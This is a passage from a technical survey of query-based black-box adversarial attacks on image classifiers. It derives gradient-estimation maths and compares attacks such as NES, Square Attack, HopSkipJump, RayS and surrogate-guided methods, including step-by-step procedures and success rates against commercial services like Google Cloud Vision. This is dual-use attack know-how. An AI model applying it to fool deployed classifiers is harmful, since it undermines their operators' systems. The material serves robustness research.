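The cosine of the angle θ between ĝ and g measures the quality of the estimate. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. Because the v_i are perpendicular to one another, ĝ·g and ‖ĝ‖² both equal the sum of the (v_i·g)², and so

$$\cos^2\theta = \frac{(\hat{g}\cdot g)^2}{\|\hat{g}\|^2\,\|g\|^2} = \sum_{i=1}^{q}\frac{(v_i \cdot g)^2}{\|g\|^2}$$

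If the attacker had a full set of d perpendicular directions, where d is the number of pixel values, the d terms would add up to exactly 1, by Pythagoras. Random directions favour no term over another, so each has an expected value of 1/d. With q of them,

$$\mathbb{E}[\cos^2\theta] = \frac{q}{d}$$

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has d = 150,528 values. With q = 50 directions, the expected squared cosine is 0.00033 and the cosine is about 0.018, so the estimate is about 89 degrees away from the true gradient. A cosine of 0.5 would require d/4, or 37,632 directions. The number of directions needed for a given cosine grows in proportion to d, so doubling the image's width and height quadruples it. NES uses two queries per direction, so 50 queries cover only 25 directions. On Inception-v3, whose images are larger, 25 directions give a cosine of about 0.01.

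A cleverer way of calculating the gradient estimate wouldn't help much. *Prior Convictions* (Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry, 2018) proved that NES gives nearly the same result as least squares, a standard way of fitting an unknown vector to a few measurements, and that least squares is optimal when the attacker knows nothing about the gradient beforehand.

### Why poor estimates are enough

A gradient estimate whose cosine with the true gradient is 0.018 still points slightly uphill. If the loss is linear, a step along the estimate raises it 1.8% as much as an equally long step along the true gradient. The rest of the step is sideways and leaves the loss unchanged. Over many steps, the sideways parts largely cancel because they are random, while the uphill parts add up.

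If the gradient stayed the same throughout the attack, T estimates from q directions each would together be about as accurate as one estimate from Tq directions. The median NES attack used 231 × 25 = 5,775 directions, which gives a cosine of about 0.15 with the true gradient. This is somewhat optimistic because the gradient changes as the picture does, though slowly. *Prior Convictions* measured a cosine of about 0.9 between the true gradients at successive steps of NES attacks.

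The attack can also succeed with many of the signs wrong. In another experiment from the same paper, the researchers took a single sign step of 0.05 on each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, using the correct sign for a randomly chosen 20% of the pixel values and a random sign for the rest. More than 60% of the photographs fooled the classifier. Half of the random signs are correct by luck, so about 60% of all signs were correct, which in Goodfellow and colleagues' linear model leaves a fifth of the full shift. A single 50-query estimate is much less accurate than that, so this experiment alone doesn't explain why NES works. It does show that the accumulated steps need only modest accuracy, at least for an untargeted attack at this limit.

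An attacker can also beat the q/d figure by knowing something about the gradient in advance. The gradient resembles the one at the previous step, and neighbouring pixels tend to have similar gradient values. *Prior Convictions* uses both facts in an attack called Bandits, which carries its gradient estimate over from step to step and works with square tiles of pixels. In untargeted attacks on Inception-v3 with at most 10,000 queries, Bandits failed on 4.6% of photographs, compared with 22.2% for NES. On the photographs where NES succeeded, Bandits needed 703 queries on average and NES needed 1,735.

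The formula explains why coarse grids help. With 3,072 values to adjust, as in ZOO, 50 directions give a cosine of about 0.13 with the part of the gradient that a coarse grid can represent. The attacker therefore gains only to the extent that the gradient is smooth.

### A photograph of skiers that Google labelled "dog"

NES can't start from the photograph of skiers, because Google Cloud Vision returned no score for "dog" there. Ilyas and colleagues got around this by starting from the other end. The attacker begins with a photograph of the target class, here a dog, and gradually turns it into the original photograph of skiers:

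1. The attacker clips the dog photograph so that no pixel value differs from the skiers by more than 0.5, half the full brightness range.
2. The attacker estimates the gradient of the "dog" score with NES and takes a step that raises it.
3. The attacker tightens the permitted difference a little, which makes the picture look more like the skiers.
4. If "dog" drops off the list, the attacker tries a smaller step, and if necessary loosens the limit again and tightens it more slowly.

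The attack ends when the picture is within the final perturbation limit and "dog" is the top label.

Google Cloud Vision was harder to attack than Inception-v3. It returned a varying number of labels, at most ten, out of several thousand that Google had not listed publicly. The scores didn't add up to one and were apparently not probabilities. The attack still produced a picture that looks like the skiers but that the service labelled "dog" with a score of 91%. The service also returned "snow" at 84% and "winter" at 67%, so it still recognized much of the scene.

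The test used a single photograph and a perturbation limit of 0.1, twice the limit in the Inception-v3 experiments. Ilyas and colleagues don't report how many queries it took. The result shows that a targeted attack on a commercial classifier with partial scores was possible in 2018, but it is little evidence of how often such attacks would succeed or how many queries they would need.

### Random search with squares

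Gradient estimation uses most of its queries to measure slopes. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, dropped the gradient altogether. Their attacker makes a random change, keeps it if it helps, and otherwise undoes it. For an untargeted attack under an ℓ∞ limit, the procedure is as follows:

1. The attacker covers the picture with vertical stripes one pixel wide. In each stripe, every colour channel (red, green and blue) goes up or down by the full limit ε, at random.
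2. The attacker picks a square at a random position. At first it covers 5% of the picture, or about 50 by 50 pixels in a picture of 224 by 224.
3. For each colour channel, the attacker chooses up or down at random and sets every value in the square to the original plus ε or minus ε accordingly.
4. The attacker queries the victim model and computes the margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. If the margin has shrunk, the change stays.
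5. The attacker repeats steps 2 to 4 until the label changes or the budget runs out. The area of the squares halves from time to time, at first after 10, 50 and 200 rounds.

Each round takes one query, and the image queried may itself be the adversarial example. With NES, the attacker makes 50 queries before updating the image.

The ℓ∞ limit suits this kind of search. If the loss is roughly linear, the best permitted change moves every value by the full ε, up or down. Square Attack considers only such changes, except where a value would leave the permitted brightness range, so the attacker only has to find the sign of each change.

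The squares suit convolutional networks, whose first layer slides a small filter across the image. A change affects the filter's output most when it fills the filter's window. With a 3-by-3 filter and 36 pixels to change, a 6-by-6 square fills the window in 16 positions, a 4-by-9 rectangle in 14, and a 3-by-12 rectangle in 10. Andriushchenko and colleagues proved that a square fills the window in the most positions of any shape built from rectangles with the same number of pixels.

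Using one sign per colour channel across the whole square also shifts the loss more where the gradient is nearly constant. The effects of the h² equal changes add up, so the shift grows with h². With independent random signs, most of the effects cancel and the typical shift grows only with h.

The researchers tested these choices on ResNet-50 with ε = 0.05. Scattered pixels with independent signs took 401 queries on average. Squares with independent signs took 153, and squares with one sign per channel took 73. Starting from random noise instead of stripes raised the average from 73 to 91. Every version succeeded on every photograph, so the averages are comparable.

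The advantage is smaller under an ℓ2 limit. The attacker can't push every value to its maximum, because a larger change in one place leaves less for the others. The ℓ2 version of Square Attack therefore moves change from one square to another. Its untargeted attack on Inception-v3 failed on 7.1% of photographs, compared with 0.3% under ℓ∞.

### Query counts, in the original papers and side by side

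The next table collects published results for Inception-v3 with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.05. The query counts cover only successful attacks. SignHunter estimates only the signs of the gradient, by flipping blocks of pixels that get smaller as the attack proceeds.

| Attack | Untargeted: failures | Untargeted: average queries | Targeted: failures | Targeted: median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 22.2% | 1,735 | 0.8% | 11,550 |
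| Bandits | 3.4% | 957 | 7.5% | 18,053 |
| SignHunter | 1.0% | 471 | 1.1% | 5,481 |
| Square Attack | 0.3% | 197 | 0.0% | 2,859 |

Untargeted attacks could use up to 10,000 queries and targeted ones up to 100,000, except for targeted NES, which could use up to a million. This difference is one reason the table doesn't show that NES beats Bandits at targeted attacks. The untargeted figures for Bandits are better than those in *Prior Convictions* because Andriushchenko and colleagues fixed an error in the Bandits code that had affected which photographs it attacked.

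Average query counts taken only over successful attacks can be misleading, because a method that fails on hard photographs appears to need few queries. Under an ℓ2 limit on Inception-v3, the rival method SimBA averaged 651 queries and Square Attack 1,100, but SimBA failed on 35.5% of the photographs. On the photographs where SimBA, Bandits and Square Attack all succeeded, SimBA averaged 647 queries and Square Attack 352.

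Some of these successes needed hardly any search. The untargeted ℓ∞ Square Attack needed a median of one query against VGG-16, an older convolutional network. On at least half of the photographs where the attack eventually succeeded, its initial random stripes fooled the network before it had used any of the returned scores. An untargeted attack at ε = 0.05 is evidently easy against such a network.

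Zheng and colleagues compared the attacks more evenly in their benchmark, running them on ResNet-50 with the same 1,000 ImageNet photographs and a tighter ℓ∞ limit of 0.03. Among the score-based attacks that don't use a surrogate, Square Attack was the best random search method and SignHunter the best gradient estimator. Targeted attacks needed more queries and succeeded less often. Zheng and colleagues allowed 100,000 queries for them, because with 10,000 most of the attacks would not have produced even one adversarial example.

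In the untargeted setting, Zheng and colleagues also varied the limit. At 1/255, the smallest possible change to an 8-bit picture, Square Attack succeeded on 31% of photographs. At 32/255, every score-based attack reached 100% except NES, which reached 79%. Differences between methods are therefore easier to see at small limits than at the generous limits used in many of the original papers.

The number of queries also depends on the victim model. For most attacks, the newer models ConvNeXt-T and ViT-B/16, a transformer, required more queries relative to the success rate than ResNet-50 or VGG-19. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to smoother, less fragmented decision boundaries. They also found that some photographs required many queries with every method, and these tended to lie far from the boundary. The low query counts from 2018 and 2019 come from older convolutional networks, so they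 probably underestimate how many queries newer networks require.

### What the scores have to reveal

The main advantage of querying the victim directly is that the attacker does not need a model that resembles it. Each query measures the victim itself, so the attacker can correct a bad step immediately and can usually raise the success rate by making more queries. A transfer attack offers no such correction when the surrogate's weaknesses differ from the victim's.

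In exchange, the attacker depends on scores that respond to small changes in the picture. *Towards Consistent and Efficient Decision-based Attacks* (2026) describes score-based attacks as following the classifier's changing confidence. A service can make those changes hard to see by rounding its scores. In the bagel experiment, "grand piano" started with a score of 0.0006%. A service that rounded to a tenth of a percent would have returned zero for it at the start and through the early part of the attack.

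Rounding in the input causes a similar problem. An 8-bit picture records brightness in steps of about 0.004, while ZOO changes a value by only 0.0001 to measure the slope. An attacker who has to upload ordinary image files can't submit such a small change and must use larger steps, which give a less accurate slope. Square Attack handles both kinds of rounding better. At ε = 0.05 it changes values by about 25 brightness levels at a time, and the attacker needs to know only whether the margin has shrunk. But if the service rounds its scores so coarsely that most squares leave the margin unchanged, the attacker discards nearly all of them and the search stalls.

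## Querying the victim directly when it returns only a label

A label changes only when the input crosses the decision boundary, and random changes to a picture almost never cross it. Suppose the boundary is flat and the shortest change that crosses it has length 1 under the ℓ2 norm. Random noise of length r typically moves the picture only r/√d towards the boundary or away from it, where d is the number of pixel values. For a 224 by 224 RGB picture, d is 150,528 and √d is about 388, so even noise of length 100 would almost never change the label.

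On the boundary itself, any nudge, however small, has about an even chance of landing on the other side. Each answer then reveals something about which way the boundary faces. Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, explain that label-only attacks therefore have to restrict their search to a narrow region around the boundary. (Where one of the two labels marks content as bad, about half of these nudges also become flagged queries.)

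The attacker usually reaches the decision boundary by starting from a picture on the other side of it from the original. For an untargeted attack, this can often be a copy of the original with enough noise that the victim model misclassifies it. For a targeted attack, it is a photograph that the model already puts in the target class. The label must change somewhere on the straight line from the starting picture to the original. From that point, the attacker moves along the boundary until the misclassified picture is close enough to the original.

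Ilyas and colleagues' label-only attack also starts from a picture of the target class, but it builds a substitute for the missing score. According to *SurFree* (Maho, Furon and Le Merrer, 2020), it queries noisy versions of a picture and derives a score from the returned labels. Each score takes many queries, which helps explain the median of 2.7 million.

### Following the boundary

Brendel, Rauber and Bethge introduced Boundary Attack in 2017. It is a random walk with a simple rule:

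1. The attacker starts from a misclassified picture.
2. The attacker changes it slightly in a random direction, keeping its distance from the original the same.
3. The attacker moves it a small step towards the original and queries the victim model.
4. If the label is still wrong, the attacker continues from the new picture. Otherwise, the attacker discards it and tries another random direction.

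The attack needs no gradient, but Xu and colleagues criticize it for relying almost entirely on random sampling and neglecting what past queries revealed. Maho and colleagues put the number of queries it needs at around a million for one ImageNet photograph.

HopSkipJump, which Chen, Jordan and Wainwright published in 2020, uses the answers to estimate the direction perpendicular to the boundary. It repeats three steps:

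1. **Binary search.** The attacker queries the midpoint between the misclassified picture and the original, keeps the half of the line on which the label changes, and repeats.
2. **Gradient estimate.** From the boundary point, the attacker makes small random nudges in many directions and queries each result. Nudges that give a wrong label count positively and the others negatively, and the attacker averages them with these signs.
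3. **Step.** The attacker moves the picture along this average, into the misclassified region, and returns to the binary search.

Each query in the first step halves the interval, so ten queries locate the boundary to within 1/1,024 of the starting distance. If the noisy picture is at a distance of 50 from the original, the remaining error is below 0.05.

The third step moves the picture away from the boundary, and the next binary search then follows a new line back to the original. If the boundary is flat, this line crosses it closer to the point directly opposite the original, which is the nearest misclassified point.

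HopSkipJump reduced the number of queries needed to tens of thousands, according to Maho and colleagues. They also point out that this kind of attack is older than adversarial examples. A watermark detector that outputs only whether an image carries a hidden mark is a label-only victim model. Researchers trying to remove such marks developed the binary search and the gradient estimate from 1997 onwards, and HopSkipJump closely resembles a watermark attack from 2006.

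### What a one-bit answer is worth

Where the decision boundary is locally flat, a label reveals only slightly less about the gradient than a score does.

Let g be the direction perpendicular to the boundary, with length 1, and let u₁ to u_q be random directions of length 1 that are perpendicular to one another. With exact scores, the attacker learns every slope g·u_i, and the expected squared cosine between the estimate and g is q/d. With labels, the attacker learns only the sign of each slope, and forms

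$$v = \frac{1}{\sqrt{q}}\sum_{i=1}^{q}\mathrm{sign}(g\cdot u_i)\,u_i$$

This vector also has length 1, so its cosine with g is simply v·g, the sum of the |g·u_i| divided by √q. Squaring that sum gives q terms of the form (g·u_i)², each with an expected value of 1/d, and q(q − 1) products of two different slopes, each with an expected value of 2/(πd). Dividing by q gives the formula that Xu and colleagues use:

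$$\mathbb{E}[\cos^2\theta] = \frac{1}{d}\left(\frac{2}{\pi}(q-1)+1\right)$$

For more than a handful of directions, this is close to 2/π times the value for exact scores. The attacker can compensate by using about π/2, or 1.57, times as many directions, so 78 signs are about as good as 50 exact slopes. This compensation works as long as q is much smaller than d, as it always is in practice. With a full set of d directions, exact slopes would recover g perfectly, while signs would give an expected squared cosine of only about 0.64.

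Each sign takes only one query to collect, because the attacker already knows that the starting point is on the boundary. NES, by comparison, uses two queries for each slope.

A factor of 1.57 can't explain why label-only attacks have needed ten or a hundred times as many queries as attacks with scores. Much of the difference comes from the queries needed to reach the boundary and stay on it. An attacker with scores starts at the original picture and learns from the first few queries which changes help, whereas an attacker with only labels starts far away and has to work back towards the original. After every step, the label-only attacker must precisely locate the boundary again, because nudges of length δ typically move a picture only δ/388 perpendicular to the boundary. If the picture is much further from the boundary than that, the model gives all the nudged copies the same label. Because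 real boundaries bend, the new gradient estimate is useful only for that stretch of the boundary.

Maho and colleagues plot the picture's distance from the original against the number of queries. HopSkipJump's curve has long plateaus because the picture doesn't get any closer while the attacker estimates the gradient. In the standard setting, the number of queries per estimate is 100 times the square root of the iteration number. The first ten estimates therefore take about 2,250 queries, during which the attacker moves the picture only ten times.

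SurFree does not estimate the gradient. The attacker draws one random direction and considers the plane that contains it, the original picture and the current boundary point. If the boundary is flat, the best points to try in this plane lie on the circle whose diameter joins the original to the boundary point. The attacker tries a few points on this circle, beginning with a turn of 30 degrees to either side, and refines the angle by binary search if one of them is misclassified. A successful turn of 30 degrees shortens the distance to the original by 13%. If every point fails, the attacker has used only a few queries and draws another direction.

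On 350 ImageNet photographs with ResNet-18 as the victim model, 23% of SurFree's results were within an ℓ2 distance of 5 after 500 queries, compared with 7% for HopSkipJump. After 2,000 queries, the figures were 50% and 13%. Part of this lead came from where SurFree searched rather than from avoiding gradient estimates. It searched mainly among smooth, low-frequency changes, while HopSkipJump worked on all pixels. When SurFree also worked on all pixels, its average distance after 1,000 queries rose from 10.2 to 17.2. Gradient estimates can also help in longer runs. QEBA, a descendant of HopSkipJump, estimates the gradient only among low-frequency changes. By 10,000 queries, its average distance was 2.09, below SurFree's 2.72.

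### Searching over directions

Another family of attacks, called *ray search*, treats the boundary as something to measure from the original picture. For each direction θ, the attacker asks how far the picture x can move before the label becomes wrong:

$$f(\theta) = \min\left\{\lambda > 0 : x + \lambda\,\frac{\theta}{\|\theta\|}\ \text{is misclassified}\right\}$$

The attacker then looks for the direction with the smallest f. Although the victim gives only a yes-or-no answer, f varies smoothly with the direction, so the attacker can use gradient descent again. But each value of f takes a binary search, which usually needs about 20 queries per direction, according to *Gradient Structure Estimation under Label-Only Oracles via Spectral Sensitivity* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026).

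Sign-OPT (2020) avoids most of these searches. The attacker measures f(θ) once, turns the direction slightly by adding a small random vector, and queries the picture at the old distance along the new direction. The boundary is closer in the new direction if the label is wrong there and further away if it's right, so one query gives the sign of the slope. The attacker typically does this for 200 random vectors, multiplies each vector by its sign, adds them up, and takes a step. Measuring f by binary search for all 200 would take about 4,000 queries instead of 200.

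RayS (2020) drops the gradient and suits the ℓ∞ limit. Like Square Attack, it considers only changes that move every pixel value by the same amount, up or down, so the direction is a list of d signs. The procedure works from coarse to fine:

1. The attacker starts with all signs positive, which brightens the whole picture evenly, and finds the distance to the boundary by binary search.
2. The attacker splits the list of signs into two halves, flips all the signs in one half, and keeps the flip if it brings the boundary closer. The attacker then tries the other half.
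3. The attacker repeats this with quarters, eighths and so on, until the distance is within the perturbation limit or the budget runs out.

Large blocks work at first because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar gradients. ADBA (2025) follows the same scheme but uses fewer binary searches. It flips two neighbouring blocks separately and tests both resulting directions at the same distance. If both give a wrong label, the attacker shortens the distance until one of them fails, and keeps the other. The attacker only needs to know which direction is better, so they don't have to measure either distance exactly.

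### How far labels fall behind scores

Suya and colleagues reported that, with 10,000 queries, attacks succeeded about 20% of the time when the victim returned only labels and nearly 100% of the time when it returned full scores. They gave these figures in a discussion of targeted attacks, so the figures probably describe those.

The gap between label-only and score-based attacks is much narrower for untargeted attacks under an ℓ∞ limit. Liu and colleagues ran RayS against ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs with ε = 0.05. It succeeded on 89.5% of the photographs within 1,000 queries and on all of them within 5,000, using 522 on average. Square Attack, which uses all the scores, averaged 73 queries on the same type of network at the same limit. The two results come from different papers and probably different photographs, so the sevenfold difference is only a rough estimate of the gap.

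With only the top score, the advantage over labels is less clear. In targeted attacks with up to 100,000 queries, SignFlip, a label-only attack that keeps the target label on top throughout, mostly beat Suya and colleagues' top-score version of Square Attack. However, the Square Attack version succeeded more than 30% of the time, compared with 20% for SignFlip, apparently at 10,000 queries, so the score may be most useful early on.

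### Faster descent and better starting directions

Sign-OPT takes each step down the slope it has just estimated, without using earlier steps. ARS-OPT, which Xu and colleagues published in December 2025, adds momentum. The attacker keeps a second vector that accumulates past steps. To look ahead to where the search is going, the attacker estimates the slope at a point between the current direction and this vector, then uses the estimate to update both.

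The momentum vector needs an unbiased estimate of the gradient, and a sign-based estimate is biased. To correct this, the attacker first forms v from the signs and measures the slope along it, which recovers only the part of the gradient that points along v. On average, this part equals the gradient multiplied by the expected squared cosine of the angle between v and the gradient, so the attacker divides by that value. With 200 directions and 150,528 pixel values, the division scales the estimate up by about 1,180. It scales the noise up by the same factor, so the attacker uses a small step size for the momentum vector.

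Xu and colleagues prove that after T iterations the expected distance is within a constant times 1/T² of the best possible, whereas ordinary gradient descent normally guarantees only 1/T. Such proofs usually require the function to be convex (bowl-shaped), and the distance to a real network's boundary isn't guaranteed to be convex. In experiments on ImageNet and CIFAR-10, their methods needed fewer queries than 13 earlier attacks, but this claim covers both ARS-OPT and a variant that also uses surrogate gradients.

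Momentum helps only once the attacker has a direction that works. Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026) argue in *GuidedRay* that finding one is a major bottleneck for targeted attacks under an ℓ∞ limit. A straight line from the original image to a photograph of a dog is certain to reach the "dog" region. A search like RayS keeps only the sign of each pixel's change along that line, not its size, so the resulting direction may miss the region.

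To see how often this happens, they took 5,000 pictures from each of three datasets and tested directions at 200 distances each. On ImageNet, the signs from a photograph of the target class led to that class 10.1% of the time, compared with 0.5% for a photograph of another class. On CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes, the rates were 38.7% and 21.5%.

If every attempt on ImageNet had an independent 10.1% chance of success, the attacker would need about ten attempts on average. But similar directions tend to fail together, so Yuan and colleagues vary the reference photographs to make the directions more diverse. They test each direction with a single query, which may miss some that the 200-step scan would catch, and use RayS to refine the first one that works. GuidedRay succeeded more often than five other label-only attacks at budgets of 500, 1,000, 3,000 and 5,000 queries. It also did so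 against models trained on adversarial examples. The attacker needs at least one picture that the victim model already assigns to the target class.

### Ten to twenty queries on commercial services

For untargeted attacks, a good starting direction can make most of the search unnecessary. DPAttack, which Liu and colleagues released in January 2026, finds one without any queries. The attacker breaks the original picture into small blocks, as JPEG compression does, and measures how strongly each frequency varies from block to block. The attacker then generates random noise with the same mix of frequencies, which gives a pattern of pixels to raise or lower, with large patches of the same sign. This works because classifiers tend to be most sensitive to the frequencies that vary most in ordinary pictures. If the pattern isn't enough, the attacker refines it much as ADBA does, but flips whole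 patches instead of cutting across them.

On ResNet-50, this starting pattern reached the boundary at a median ℓ∞ distance of 0.069. The all-positive start that RayS uses reached it at 0.533, more than half the full brightness range.

Liu and colleagues then attacked four commercial image-labelling services with photographs from ImageNet. Because the calls were expensive, they compared DPAttack only with ADBA. The table gives the success rate and the average number of queries for the version of DPAttack that chooses the block size during the attack.

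| Service | DPAttack, ε = 0.05 | ADBA, ε = 0.05 | DPAttack, ε = 0.1 | ADBA, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagga | 100%, 20 queries | 83%, 105 queries | 100%, 16 queries | 99%, 70 queries |
| Google Cloud Vision | 100%, 19 | 53%, 28 | 100%, 16 | 68%, 26 |
| Tencent | 75%, 20 | 33%, 26 | 97%, 16 | 56%, 35 |
| Baidu | 90%, 20 | 65%, 26 | 99%, 16 | 80%, 27 |

Another version, with the block size fixed in advance, averaged 8 to 14 queries at ε = 0.1. But Liu and colleagues chose the size that had given the best average success rate, and a real attacker wouldn't know which size that was.

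The way the attack begins explains most of these very low query counts. The attacker first applies the pattern at half the full brightness range and then keeps halving its strength: 0.5, 0.25, 0.125, 0.0625. The fourth query brings the strength below 0.1, and a fifth, at 0.031, brings it below 0.05. If the attacker tests four block sizes side by side, reaching these thresholds takes 16 and 20 queries, almost exactly the averages in the table. On most photographs, then, the attack probably succeeded before any refinement. The victim's answers determined little more than the strength of a pattern that the attacker had prepared in advance.

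The limits are loose. At ε = 0.1, every pixel value may change by about 25 of the 255 brightness steps, about three times the common limit of 8/255. Changing every value in a 224 by 224 pixel picture by that much produces a total change with an ℓ2 length of about 39. When Liu and colleagues instead limited the ℓ2 length to 5 in attacks on ResNet-50, the same version of DPAttack succeeded on 18% of photographs within 100 queries and 63.5% within 5,000.

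The measure of success is also lenient, since Liu and colleagues count an untargeted attack as successful whenever the top label changes. A labelling service has thousands of overlapping labels, so changing "dog" to "puppy" would count as much as changing it to "piano". The query averages leave out failures, so ADBA's average of 26 queries on Tencent at ε = 0.05 covers only the third of photographs on which it worked.

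DPAttack needed more queries against harder victim models. At ε = 0.05, it succeeded on 66% of photographs within 100 queries against ResNet-50, but on 48% against the transformer ViT-B/32. Against a network trained on adversarial examples, it reached 48.5% with 1,000 queries, slightly more than ADBA's 45%. Liu and colleagues don't claim that the method carries over to targeted attacks. They expect the starting pattern to be less useful there because it doesn't point towards a particular class.

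## Using surrogate gradients to cut queries

Hybrid attacks use a surrogate in one or more of three ways. The attacker can craft an adversarial example on the surrogate and use it as the starting point for the search. The attacker can also use the surrogate's gradient to choose which directions to try next during the search. Finally, the attacker can retrain the surrogate on the victim model's outputs so that its gradient gives better directions later on.

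Most of the theory concerns directions. The attacker computes the surrogate's gradient without querying the victim model and uses it as a first guess at the victim's gradient. Researchers call this guess a *transfer-based prior*.

### What one good direction is worth

Suppose the victim model returns scores and its loss is linear near the picture. Let g be the victim's gradient and v the surrogate's, both scaled to length 1, and let a = v·g be the cosine of the angle between them. The attacker measures the slope of the victim's loss along v and along q − 1 random directions, all perpendicular to v and to one another. Ma, Xu and colleagues (2025) note in *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-Label Attacks with Transfer-Based Priors* that the best estimate from these measurements is the projection of g onto the measured directions. The squared cosine between this estimate and g is the sum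 of the squared slopes, as it is with random directions alone.

The slope along v contributes a². The rest of g has a squared length of 1 − a² and lies in the d − 1 dimensions perpendicular to v, where d is the number of pixel values. Each random direction captures 1/(d − 1) of it on average, and so

$$\mathbb{E}[\cos^2\theta] = a^2 + (1-a^2)\,\frac{q-1}{d-1}$$

For a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, d is 150,528, so 50 random directions give an expected squared cosine of 0.00033 by the q/d rule. If a = 0.1, replacing one of them with the surrogate's direction raises this to 0.0103, which is 31 times as much. The surrogate's direction contributes 0.01 and each random direction about 1/150,528, so the surrogate's direction contributes as much as about 1,505 random ones.

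A cosine of 0.1 is an angle of 84 degrees, so a surrogate gradient can be almost perpendicular to the true one and still save many queries. Suya, Chi and colleagues (2019), in *Hybrid Batch Attacks*, gave up on using surrogate gradients as a guide because they found cosines close to zero on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and others had reported the same for ImageNet. But a surrogate direction with cosine a is as useful as a²d random ones, where d is the number of input dimensions, so a small cosine is more useful on a larger image. At a = 0.1, the surrogate's direction replaces about 8 random directions on an MNIST digit and 31 on a CIFAR-10 picture. Their conclusion is therefore easier to defend for those small pictures than for larger images such as ImageNet's.

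As a approaches zero, the expected squared cosine falls to (q − 1)/(d − 1), and the attacker wastes one of the q measurements. The surrogate's direction is as useful as a random one when a = 1/√d, or about 0.0026 here, because that is the typical magnitude of a random direction's cosine. A negative cosine does no harm, because the measured slope is then negative and the attacker moves the other way.

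A bad prior therefore does little harm if the attacker measures the slope along it separately, but it does more if the attacker follows it without checking or mixes it into every other measurement.

### Deciding how far to trust the surrogate

P-RGF, an attack by Cheng, Dong and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior*, does mix the prior into every measurement, so it needs a rule for how much to use. Each direction it queries has the form

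$$u_i = \sqrt{\lambda}\,v + \sqrt{1-\lambda}\,\xi_i$$

where ξᵢ is a random direction of length 1 perpendicular to v. The weight λ runs from 0, which ignores the surrogate, to 1, which uses nothing else.

Cheng and colleagues derived the best weight for any a, q and d. It is 0 when a² is at most 1/(d + 2q − 2), and 1 when a² is at least (2q − 1)/(d + 2q − 2). For Inception-v3, with d = 268,203 pixel values and q = 50 queries, the limits on the cosine a are 0.0019 and 0.019. Above the upper limit, the attacker uses the surrogate's gradient as the estimate and skips the 50 queries.

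The attacker doesn't know a, but can estimate it with a few queries. One query gives the slope along v, which is a times the length of the victim model's gradient. To find that length, the attacker measures the slope along ten random directions. The average squared slope is about 1/d of the squared length, so multiplying by d and taking the square root gives an estimate of the length, with a typical error of about a fifth. The length changes slowly during the attack, so the attacker measures it only every ten steps.

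Cheng and colleagues tested this on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with ResNet-152 as the surrogate. The attacks were untargeted, with an ℓ2 limit that allowed an average change of about 8 brightness steps out of 255 per pixel value. The table gives the average number of queries per successful attack. Every version of the attack succeeded on at least 96.5% of the photographs.

| Directions | Inception-v3 | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 |
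|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1,309 | 749 | 673 |
| With surrogate, weight fixed at 0.5 | 1,119 | 710 | 635 |
| With surrogate, calculated weight | 745 | 331 | 265 |
| Random, on a coarse grid | 910 | 372 | 429 |
| Coarse grid and surrogate, calculated weight | 649 | 250 | 232 |

With a fixed weight of 0.5, the surrogate hardly helped, and on Inception-v3 the success rate fell from 97.7% to 96.5%. The calculated weight cut queries by 43% to 61%, or by 29% to 46% when the attack already searched on a coarse grid of pixels. Part of the surrogate's benefit apparently comes from the knowledge that gradients are smooth, which the attacker can have without a surrogate.

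The surrogate's gradient matched the victim model's more closely at the start of an attack than later, which is another reason not to fix the weight in advance.

### Random directions that change the scores

Most random changes to a picture barely affect a classifier's scores. Tashiro, Song and Ermon (2020), in *Diversity Can Be Transferred*, use a surrogate to find random directions that do. Their method, Output Diversified Sampling (ODS), gives each of the surrogate's class scores a random weight between −1 and 1, adds up the weighted scores, and takes the gradient of the sum:

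$$v_{\text{ODS}} = \frac{\nabla_x\left(w\cdot F(x)\right)}{\left\|\nabla_x\left(w\cdot F(x)\right)\right\|}$$

F(x) is the list of the surrogate's scores, and w is the list of random weights. New weights give a new direction, so the attacker can generate as many directions as needed. With VGG-19 as the surrogate and ResNet-50 as the victim, the victim's scores varied ten times as much across images changed in ODS directions as across images changed by ordinary noise. Surrogates with random, untrained parameters gave no such benefit.

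For ImageNet, every ODS direction is a combination of 1,000 class gradients, so the directions lie in a space of at most 1,000 dimensions instead of 150,528. If the victim model's gradient lay entirely in that space and the directions covered it evenly, 50 of them would give a cosine of about 0.22. The actual figure is lower because a victim model's gradient lies only partly in that space.

ODS can replace the random directions in many existing attacks. SimBA, for example, moves the image a fixed distance along a direction, queries the victim model, and tries the opposite direction if the first move didn't help. Using ODS directions from four surrogates cut SimBA's average number of queries against ResNet-50 from 909 to 242 for untargeted attacks and from 7,114 to 3,503 for targeted ones.

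Tashiro and colleagues also built ODS-RGF, which estimates gradients from ODS directions. With one surrogate, an ℓ∞ limit of 0.05 and up to 10,000 queries, it succeeded in 92.0% of targeted attacks, compared with 65.3% for P-RGF and 25.0% for purely random directions. ODS-RGF averaged 985 queries and P-RGF averaged 2,123. In untargeted attacks at the same ℓ∞ limit, ODS-RGF averaged 74 queries and P-RGF averaged 88.

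### Following the surrogate until it fails

These methods all assume that the surrogate's own gradient needs a good deal of help. Lord, Mueller and Bertinetto (2022), in *Attacking Deep Networks with Surrogate-Based Adversarial Black-Box Methods Is Easy*, argue that researchers overestimate how often it fails. Their attack is called GFCS, for "Gradient First, Coimage Second", and the coimage is the space of ODS directions. It works as follows:

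1. The attacker computes the surrogate's gradient at the current picture. The loss is the margin between the victim model's top class and the runner-up, or the target class in a targeted attack.
2. The attacker moves the picture a fixed distance along this gradient, brings it back within the perturbation limit if necessary, and queries the victim model. If the victim model's own margin hasn't moved the right way, the attacker tries the opposite direction.
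3. If one of the two moves helps, the attacker keeps it and returns to step 1.
4. If neither helps, the attacker tries random ODS directions until one does, then returns to step 1.

The attacker doesn't need to calculate a weight or estimate a cosine, because the victim model's score decides whether each move stays.

Lord and colleagues ran untargeted attacks on 2,000 ImageNet photographs, with ResNet-152 as the surrogate and the same ℓ2 limit as in the P-RGF tests. They report medians because a few very hard photographs can skew an average.

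| Attack | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
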